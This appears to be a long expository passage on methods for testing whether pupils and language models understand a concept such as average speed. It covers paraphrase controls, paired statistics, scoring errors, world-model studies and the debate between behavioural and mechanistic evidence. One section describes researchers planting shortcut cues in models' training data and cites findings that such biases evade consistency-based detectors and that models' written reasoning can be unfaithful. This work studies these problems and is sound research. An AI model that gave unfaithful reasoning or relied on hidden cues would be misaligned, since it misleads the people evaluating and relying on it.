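Repeating the original question is the natural comparison for a paraphrase. For a variant that changes an irrelevant detail, a paraphrase is a better comparison, because any edit might alter the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical examination questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone doesn't show that its answers depend on gender. They recommend paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the edit under test, since a longer edit would probably cause more changes.

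Counting changed answers ignores the direction of the changes. In another test, the same researchers had models identify people's occupations from short biographies and found a small but clear gender bias that consistently pushed the answers one way. Direction is even more useful when the tester has listed the shortcuts in advance, because wrong answers that are all midpoints are unlikely to be random slips, even if the error rate is no higher than usual.

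### Why variants of one item are not independent

A template can produce thousands of questions, which makes it easy to overestimate how much evidence they provide. Suppose a learner scores 80% on 5,000 questions from 100 templates with 50 variants each. If the answers were independent, the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. But if the learner gets all 50 variants of a template either right or wrong together, each template provides only one independent result. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points.

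Most learners fall between these extremes. They find some templates easier than others, but don't do equally well on every variant of a template. ICLR Blogposts reports a sign of this dependence in GSM-Symbolic, where scores on the 50 versions of the test varied less than would be expected if the questions were independent, probably because all versions shared the same 100 templates.

A made-up example shows how much this affects the conclusions. For each of eight templates, two language models, P and Q, answer the original question five times and then answer five variants of that question. The table shows the number of right answers out of five.

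| Template | Original (P and Q alike) | P on variants | Q on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **38 of 40 (95%)** | **32 of 40 (80%)** | **32 of 40 (80%)** |

Both models' accuracy drops by 15 points. If a tester treats all the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 29 points for each model. The tester would conclude that both are probably brittle, and to the same degree.

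#### Paired comparison

A *paired comparison* calculates the drop for each template first, so that a hard template counts equally against the original and the variants. Q drops 20 points on six templates and zero on two. The average is still 15 points, but the interval is now about 7 to 23 because the drops are similar. P drops 100 points on one template and between −20 and 20 on the others. Its interval is about −16 to 46 points, so P's results don't show whether its accuracy would drop on a new set of templates.

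P's results do give some evidence about template 5. If new numbers made no difference and five of the ten answers happened to be right, the chance that all five would be on the original is 1 in 252. Across the eight templates where this could have happened, the chance of seeing it at least once is still only about 3%. The tester should first check the official answers to the variants of template 5. If they are correct, P's wrong answers may come from a shortcut.

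Counting only the templates on which a model got every variant right would have been misleading here. P got all five variants right on four templates and Q on none, so Q would look far worse, even though both models answered the same number of questions correctly.

#### Resampling by template

The intervals above are rough because eight drops are few and, for P, very uneven. *Bootstrapping* estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data:

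1. Draw eight templates at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers to each drawn template together.
3. Calculate the average drop.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step is the important one, because resampling the 80 answers separately would again treat them as independent. Template 5 is missing from about a third of P's resamples, since (7/8)<sup>8</sup> = 0.34, and about 12% of all P's resamples show no drop. For Q, the drop disappears only if every one of the eight draws is template 4 or 7, which happens about once in 65,000 resamples. Bootstrapping can't make up for a small sample, though, and a real test should have dozens of templates.

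#### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* is useful when the tester wants to allow for several influences at once, such as the size of the numbers. The simplest version for this purpose is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βV* + *u*

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and *β* is the effect of using a variant. The *random intercept* *u* varies by template and is positive for easy ones and negative for hard ones. The model assumes that the values of *u* follow a bell curve centred on zero.

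Suppose *β* is −0.5, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.61. On a template where the learner gets 90% of originals right, the odds fall from 9 to about 5.5, so accuracy falls to 85%. On a harder template, accuracy falls from 50% to 38%. The drop in percentage points therefore depends on how hard the template is, even when *β* is the same.

This model lets templates differ in difficulty but assumes that a variant changes the log-odds by the same amount for all of them. That assumption is clearly wrong for P. A tester can let *β* vary between templates too, or combine the model with bootstrapping. Długosz and colleagues took the second approach in their re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic, resampling the templates 2,000 times. They had first fitted each model once and used the standard significance formula, which gave two more significant results than bootstrapping did, one of them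 from a fit that had failed.

The language models in a study aren't independent either. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested 48 models but did not treat them as 48 separate pieces of evidence about each language, which would have made the estimates look too precise. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their judges by the company that trained them, since seven of the 25 came from one company. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks, but they could show that the loss exceeded 2 points, the minimum they had set for practical importance, on only two.

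### Mistakes in the scoring

Even a careful analysis will go wrong if the scorer rejects right answers. A learner could answer item A with "40", "forty kilometres an hour" or "two thirds of a kilometre a minute". A program that accepts only "40" will mark the others wrong. If one rewording encourages answers in words, the learner will look brittle.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models arises in this way. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. They presented each question with 12 *prompt templates*, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself. On five of the benchmarks they could compare two ways of scoring. One was the usual automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions uses the probability the model assigns to each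 option instead of a written answer. The other used a language model to judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates with the automatic method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.) The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

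A scoring program can do just as well if it recognises different ways of writing the same expression. The automatic method for MATH, a set of competition problems, already did this, and the rankings were equally stable with either method.

These averages hide some changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 was always right or always wrong on 86% of the questions. Its overall accuracy was 90%, so if its errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 29%. It therefore mostly missed the same questions each time. But on MATH, GPT-4.1 mini was right with some templates and wrong with others on 16 of the 50 problems. The models ran on settings that should make their answers repeatable, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of this. Hua and colleagues treat such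 figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is fair for the average scores but not for a tester who wants to know whether a model can reliably solve a particular problem.

Judges also make mistakes, and Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that they can change their verdicts when their instructions change. A tester who uses a judge should keep its instructions fixed and have people check a sample of its marks from every version of the test. Checking only the originals would miss a judge that is too harsh on another version.

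### How many rewordings are enough

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks with many versions of the prompts. Scores varied substantially with the wording, and the ranges for different models often overlapped so much that a researcher could have chosen a prompt to favour one model or another.

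Both studies use GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, but they didn't make the same changes. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Lior and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, so a model that tends to pick the first option could gain or lose marks. On SimpleQA, they drew a different 1,000 questions for each run, which would change the score even if the wording had no effect. They also ran GPT-4o on a setting that makes its answers vary between runs, and didn't subtract this variation. Their results show that a single score can be unreliable, but not how much of that unreliability comes from wording.

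Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equally good. If both do worse on the same difficult prompts, one could beat the other on every prompt even though their ranges overlap. A paired comparison would show this.

Their method for choosing the number of prompt versions is still useful:

1. Choose an acceptable error, such as 1 percentage point, and how often the result should be within it, such as 90% of the time.
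2. Run one cheap model on a large number of versions, such as 100, and treat its average score as the true one.
3. Find the smallest number of randomly chosen versions whose average is close enough to the true one often enough. Do the same for the variance of the scores.
4. Test all the models on that many versions.

A rough formula gives the same kind of estimate for the average. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* points across versions, keeping the error within 1 point 90% of the time takes about (1.645*s*)<sup>2</sup> versions. That is 11 versions if *s* is 2, and 43 if *s* is 4. The number depends on both the model and the benchmark, but Lior and colleagues found that a small Llama model needed at least as many versions as a larger one, so a pilot test with the small model would have indicated enough versions for both. The method can never give a number above the 100 versions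 used in the second step, because it treats their average as exact.

Testing more versions of each item makes its average score more precise, but it can't correct a faulty paraphrase or a bad scorer. It also doesn't make up for having too few different items.

### A pass mark and a limit on ridiculous answers

A tester may also want to decide whether a learner understands a whole subject. For this, Leyton-Brown and Shoham require an average score above a pass mark and a very low probability of ridiculous answers. They also calculate how many questions a tester must draw independently from the subject to check both conditions. The table shows what a test can establish with 95% confidence.

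| Questions | Average score is at least (if the learner scores 0.9) | Probability of a ridiculous answer is at most (if there are none) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.0003 |

The lower bound on the score comes from a function that measures how badly a supposed true average *y* fits an observed average *x*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x* ÷ *y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *y*))

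For *n* questions, the bound is the smallest *y* for which *d*(*x*, *y*) is at most ln(20) ÷ *n*. The 20 comes from accepting a 1 in 20 chance of error. With *x* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the bound is 0.81, so the learner clears a pass mark of 0.7 or 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.85, the tester can't conclude that the learner should pass or that it should fail, because 0.85 lies between 0.81 and the matching upper bound of 0.96.

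Testing the limit on ridiculous answers takes far more questions. After *n* questions without a ridiculous answer, the upper bound on their probability is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.0003 after 10,000 questions. Meeting the first section's limit of about one in 2,000 would take roughly 5,800 questions without a ridiculous answer. A learner who gave three ridiculous answers in 10,000 would not meet it, because the bound would be 0.0009. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that no school examination could be this long. If people have to assess a model's answers at $10 each, 10,000 answers cost $100,000.

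Ten thousand variants of 100 templates are not independent questions, so they can't support a bound of 0.0003 for the whole subject. The marking error rate also has to be below that bound. A judge that wrongly calls one answer in 1,000 ridiculous would report about ten in a test of 10,000, even if the learner never gave one.

### Letting a procedure stand in for many questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a way to ask fewer questions. If a learner explains an answer by giving a procedure, such as a formula or a computer program, the tester can work out what it would produce for every question it covers. The learner gets credit for those questions without answering them, and the tester asks only about the rest of the subject.

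Suppose half the questions in a subject are about trips made up of parts at constant speed, and half are about trips where the speed changes continuously. A learner states that average speed is total distance divided by total time, and shows how to find both for any trip of the first kind. The tester gives full marks for that half, then asks 100 questions about the second half, on which the learner scores 0.9. The lower bound for the second half is 0.81, so the lower bound for the whole subject is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.91. If the tester had instead drawn all 100 questions from the whole subject and the learner had scored 0.95, which is the average of 1 and 0.9, the lower bound would have been only 0.88.

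The uncertainty now applies to only half the subject, so it halves. Without the procedure, the tester would have needed about four times as many questions to halve the uncertainty about the average score, and about twice as many to halve the uncertainty about ridiculous answers.

The saving depends on two assumptions:

- The learner really used the procedure it stated.
- It would use that procedure reliably on every question the procedure covers.

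Ana violates the first assumption because she said she divided the distance by the time but used the harmonic mean. The second assumption fails for a pupil who normally divides the distance by the time but takes the midpoint when she is in a hurry. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, partly because they had seen ChatGPT give convincing but worthless explanations. Ana's statement would meet that requirement even though it misdescribed her method.

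A tester can check the assumptions by asking some of the covered questions anyway, including probes for the likely shortcuts. If 60 randomly chosen answers all match the procedure, the tester can be 95% confident that the learner departs from it on no more than about 5% of such questions. That is enough to support an estimate of the average score, but showing that ridiculous answers occur less than once in 2,000 questions would again take thousands of checks. A language model can avoid much of this problem by writing a program and having a computer run it for every question, but the tester then has evidence of how the model performs with the program, not how it would answer without it.

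## Deciding what a set of results shows

After using several kinds of probe, a tester usually has some passes and some failures. A single failure can have many causes, but the pattern of results across probes often narrows them down. The table assumes the tester has already ruled out chance and scoring mistakes.

| Pattern | Leading interpretation | Main rival | Next probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording, wrong in paraphrases | Relies on familiar wording | One unfamiliar word, or a faulty paraphrase | Replace only the suspect word |
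| Stable under paraphrase, fails contrast pairs | Ignores the detail that changes the answer | Misread that detail | Ask what the detail says, then give another pair |
| Right on the original, wrong with new numbers | Memorised the answer | The arithmetic is harder | Ask which calculation to do, without the result |
| Wrong only when there is an irrelevant clause | Doesn't know which facts belong in the calculation | The clause could reasonably matter | Use a clause about a different car |
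| Good application, poor explanation | Understands but can't put it into words | Follows a procedure without knowing why it works | Ask for a drawing, or a prediction without calculation |
| Good explanation, poor application | Memorised the explanation | Understands, but falls back on a habit | Give a reminder of the rule, then new items without one |
| Passes everything | Robust understanding | An unlisted shortcut, or contamination | Invent a new kind of item, or hold an interview |
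| Fails everything | Lacks the concept | The instructions or answer format get in the way | Test the concept in an easier format |

As with the list of shortcuts, the tester should write down what each interpretation predicts before giving the next probe.

### A pupil and a model

Emil gets items A, B and C right in several wordings. He also answers 50 km/h for a trip of 30 kilometres at 30 km/h and 120 kilometres at 60 km/h, which neither the midpoint nor the harmonic mean of the two speeds would give. But when the tester asks why the answer to item A is below 45, he says, "Because it's 120 divided by 3."

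Emil applies the idea well but explains it poorly. More calculations won't show whether he understands it, because dividing total distance by total time works for all these trips, whether or not he knows why the slow part counts for more. The tester asks him to draw item A as a strip of time, then to say without calculating what would happen to the average if the slow part got longer. Emil shades two of the three hours as slow and says the average would drop, "because there'd be even more of this". He probably understood all along and had trouble finding the words. If he had needed to invent distances and calculate, it would have seemed more likely that he knew only the procedure, although he could still solve every trip of this kind.

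Suppose a language model answers 40 to item A in all ten wordings, but also answers 40 to item C, the trip with equal times, in nine of ten new conversations. Its answers are stable under paraphrase, but it fails a contrast pair. When the tester asks how far the car travels in each part of item C, the model correctly gives 60 and 120 kilometres, so it did not misread the question.

Two shortcuts could still explain the answer, since the harmonic mean and a memorised textbook answer are both 40. The tester then asks for the average speed over equal times at 20 and 80 km/h. The right answer is 50, the harmonic mean is 32 and the memorised answer is still 40. The model outputs 32, so it is probably using the harmonic mean, which is the formula for equal distances.

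The tester then tells the model to work out the total distance and total time first, and it answers 50. The model could also have got 50 by taking the midpoint of the two speeds, so the tester gives it the trip of 30 and 120 kilometres with the same instruction. It answers 50 again, where the midpoint would be 45. The tester can report that the model finds the right average when told to use the totals, but otherwise applies the formula for equal distances to trips with equal times. This is more useful than saying only that the model does or doesn't understand average speed.

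### Comparing people and machines fairly

The tester gave Emil and the model different help, so these results don't show that Emil understands average speed better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. Testers can make the mistake of reading human abilities into a machine too easily, or of dismissing an ability because the machine doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second mistake *anthropodenial*.

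*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes one form of this bias, *auxiliary oversight*, as the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the competence it was meant to measure. A very nervous student can fail a test despite knowing the material, and the choice of task can also hide a model's competence. For example, a model might do badly when asked to judge a sentence's grammar, even if it reliably gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair.

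Testers may also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this *anthropofabulation* in 2013. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. If slips don't count against people's competence, some of the model's errors may not count against its competence either.

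A fair comparison follows these rules:

1. Give both the same instructions, worked examples and practice.
2. Allow both the same aids, such as a calculator, and enough time or space to work.
3. Check that both can handle the answer format, using questions that don't need the concept.
4. Test people on the same items, mark them in the same way, and report who they were.
5. Apply the same rule to slips, hints and second attempts.

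Identical test conditions can favor one learner over another. Text that runs up and down a grid is unusually hard for a language model to read, while a person probably couldn't remember a chain of 1,024 objects. The tester can give each learner a format that suits it, but should report that the formats differed and avoid treating the scores as directly comparable.

The fourth rule matters because people often do worse than testers expect. In Fascendini and colleagues' study of edited riddles, people answered only about four in five correctly, so assuming a perfect human score would have overstated the gap between people and models by about 20 points.

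### Trying the probes on planted shortcuts

Every interpretation in the first table is an inference about a hidden method. To check how good these inferences are, a tester needs a learner whose method is known. Nobody can give a pupil a shortcut and be sure that he uses it, but researchers can come close with a model. They add a cue to its training examples that correlates with the right answer, and they train a control model on examples where the cue is unrelated to the answer. Then they test both models on examples where the cue is helpful, misleading or missing.

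*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) did this with models that rate the quality of images, using four cues, including a numerical hint and an arbitrary label (A or B). While the cue still matched people's ratings, the models trained on it ranked the images better than their controls did, with correlations 0.026 to 0.069 higher, so an ordinary test would have made the models with a shortcut look better.

Changing the cue showed that the models trained on it relied on it. For numerical hints and descriptions of an image's source, the change produced a shift above 1.3 in these models and below 0.01 in their controls. The original model responded to both cues before this training, so without comparing against it, the researchers would have attributed too much of the effect to the training. For the arbitrary label, removing the cue returned the trained model to the level of its control.

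*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) measures the *shortcut rate* alongside accuracy on questions unlike the training examples. Low accuracy could just mean that the model handles unfamiliar questions poorly, but a high shortcut rate shows which rule it learned.

#### Why easy items can hide a shortcut

The effect of a cue also depends on how clear the rest of the question is. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, study edits that change only the cue. If the task is to identify someone's occupation from a biography, for example, an edit might change the names and pronouns. They assume that the model has learned the training data perfectly, and that the cue and the relevant content are independent among examples with the same right answer. In that case:

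log-odds of "yes" = log-odds from the relevant content + ln(*P*(cue | yes) ÷ *P*(cue | no))

Suppose cue X appears in 90% of the "yes" examples and 10% of the "no" examples, and cue Y appears in all the others. Cue X multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and cue Y divides them by 9.

| Probability of "yes" from the content alone | With cue X | With cue Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% |

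The model relies on the cue equally in both rows, but the misleading cue changes its answer only in the first. A tester who planted misleading cues only in easy questions might see no wrong answers and conclude that the model ignored the cues. Harder questions show this reliance more clearly, and so do the model's probabilities, if the tester can see them.

#### Where probes fail

Checking for consistency is a poor way to detect a planted shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) controlled the strength of false associations in models' training and found that the resulting errors were consistent and confident, so detectors that look for inconsistency or low confidence missed them.

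A new set of questions can also fail to expose a shortcut if the same shortcut works on it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined natural shortcuts in SQuAD, a test of finding answers in passages. For most of the other question-answering datasets, a model trained on that dataset relied on those shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD, or more. A good score on one of those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a SQuAD-trained model has no shortcut.

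A shortcut can exist in the training data without a model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues in MNLI, the training set used in the HANS study. In MNLI, for example, "never" tends to go with contradictions. They had one language model remove each cue without changing the right answer, had a second check the rewrites, and then measured whether the tested model's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, relied on only six. The cues for contradiction that affected BERT had no such effect on RoBERTa. A tester who finds a suspicious pattern in a textbook or training set therefore still has to change the cue and see whether the answers change.

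Planted shortcuts can also test methods that examine a model more directly, such as *salience methods*, which are meant to highlight the words that most influenced a model's answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) found that a salience method that worked well in one case sometimes did not work for another model or a more complex shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that people's opinions about which words matter can't replace this test, because the model may be using different words.

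Written reasoning may be least reliable when a shortcut is available. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial calculations in which certain numbers were clues to the solution. The models relied more on skipping steps when a problem contained one of those numbers.

For average speed, a tester could train a model to use the midpoint rule but solve other problems correctly. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim in algebra, with models that reproduce one misconception but reason correctly on problems it doesn't affect. If the tester's items don't identify the midpoint model, they need work before anyone uses them on pupils. Even items that identify it may miss natural shortcuts, which can be weaker, occur in combination, or be missing from the tester's list.

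### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers can also train a model in a small world whose rules they know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on directions through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random routes.

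All three models gave valid routes for 96–99% of new pairs of places. The researchers then replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones that still left the destination reachable. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on varied shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
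| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A driver who knew the streets would recover from a detour, so the first two models clearly lacked something that their ordinary scores did not show. The third did much better, perhaps because it had already learned from random routes how to continue from unlikely places.

Vafa and colleagues also explain why a high rate of legal moves can mean very little. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which players continue until the board is full. Any column is a legal choice until it fills up, so a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

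To see what map the third model might have learned, they tried to reconstruct one from its routes. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

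#### Inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion after examining the internal activity of the model trained on random routes. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could use these patterns to read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

To check that the model used these patterns, the researchers edited its activity so that it represented a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next move was correct for the new position. This never happened without an edit, and it happened in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's pattern.

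According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but makes errors because it loses track of its position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. On long routes unlike those in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't cause an error.

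When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of ordinary routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsher test, where detours often forced the model to take the legal turn it rated least likely, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so a weak signal is probably not the only problem.

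Their results were worse for the other two models. Position was readable with at least 90% accuracy at only about 13% of intersections in a model trained on shortest routes, and 17% in one trained on varied shortest routes. Neither model completed more than 0.2% of the harsher detour routes. The original conclusion that these two models lacked a coherent map still looks reasonable.

A model that encodes streets more accurately won't necessarily navigate them much better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposed training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models, one trained with this extra goal and one without. Their measure of how well the model encoded the streets rose from 81.9% to 94.8% with the extra goal, but success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

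### Planets without gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and used a program to find a formula that matched its answers.

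Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas recovered were nonsense, and each sample of solar systems gave a different one. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

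Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one law. But the way they encoded positions may have been part of the problem. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the model began with no information about which intervals were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model's internal codes for the intervals gave only a rough map of space, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model would struggle to work out distances, and therefore forces.

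Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation with one planet, gave new models ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions each model could use and checked which quantities they could read from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Force (*R*<sup>2</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
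| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A model given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, while a model given only two positions seems to work from the force, as Newton did. The models with a longer history predicted more accurately because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A tester who judged the models only by their predictions would have preferred the one that represented force less precisely.

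These readings show what information the model contains. They are weaker evidence than the edits to the taxi model, because a model can contain information it doesn't use. A useful next test would be to push the planet suddenly halfway through its orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to all the past positions should make wrong predictions until the positions from before the push drop out of its history. A model that uses the force to make its predictions should recover as soon as it has two positions from after the push.

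### Can behaviour settle the matter?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think behaviour is enough to judge understanding. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that our whole idea of something consists of its practical effects. On this view, once a learner's answers meet their standard, looking inside it adds no useful information. Christopher Potts and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests are open to manipulation and overfitting, and preferred other evidence, including the system's internal workings. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject this view and reply that nobody has said precisely enough what to look for inside.

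The classic objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981, he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say at every point in a conversation of limited length, and answers by looking up the reply. It would pass any conversational test within that limit, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking. If he is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent. The same argument seems to apply to understanding.

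The best reply is that a machine that stored the answer to every possible problem could never exist. Suppose each part of a trip has a speed and a distance, both whole numbers from 1 to 100. A table of all two-part trips would need 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, entries, which a computer could easily store. A table of all 20-part trips would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a learner reliably solves randomly chosen 20-part trips, its answers alone therefore show that it is calculating.

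Block could accept all of this, because he was challenging the idea that intelligence consists in behaving a certain way, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to challenge a definition. Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer their framework as a definition as well as a test, so the objection applies to them. They could answer that the imaginary machine does understand, since it would be as useful as someone who worked out every reply. That answer is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe. In practice, the size argument protects their test as long as the questions come from a large enough range and the learner has not seen them before. A real model may be doing much the same as Block's machine when it answers questions that were in its training data.

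#### Evidence from internal mechanisms

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take the opposite approach and look for signs of understanding in a model's mechanisms, as the title of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests. Their later work with Freitas on the taxi model is a good argument for this approach. The model's routes made its map look incoherent, but a model with a good map that tracks its position poorly could produce the same routes. Only the internal evidence distinguished between these explanations. In that study, they look for an internal structure that matches the streets and for evidence that the model uses it to choose its turns. Block's machine would have no such structure because it would contain only a list.

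One objection is that researchers can often read several different descriptions of the world from the same model. Vafa and colleagues point out in the orbit study that reading alone can't show which of these the model uses. Editing the model's activity is a good way to find out, but it works best when researchers know what to look for. Beckmann and colleagues had a complete street map to compare with the model. Nobody has a comparably complete account of what understanding average speed involves, let alone justice or evolution.

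Leyton-Brown and Shoham could also reply that the edits count as evidence only because they change the model's behaviour. If changing the position signal had not affected the next turn, nobody would say that the model was using its map. But the edits still provide evidence that ordinary questions do not, because no list of starting points and destinations can change the position signal without changing anything else.

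The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The taxi model trained on random routes represents almost every intersection accurately, yet 8.5% of its routes in the main test included an illegal move. If an illegal move counts as a ridiculous answer, then by Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard the model clearly doesn't understand how to get around Manhattan. That conclusion is what matters to a passenger, but an engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know that its map is mostly sound and its position signal is too weak.
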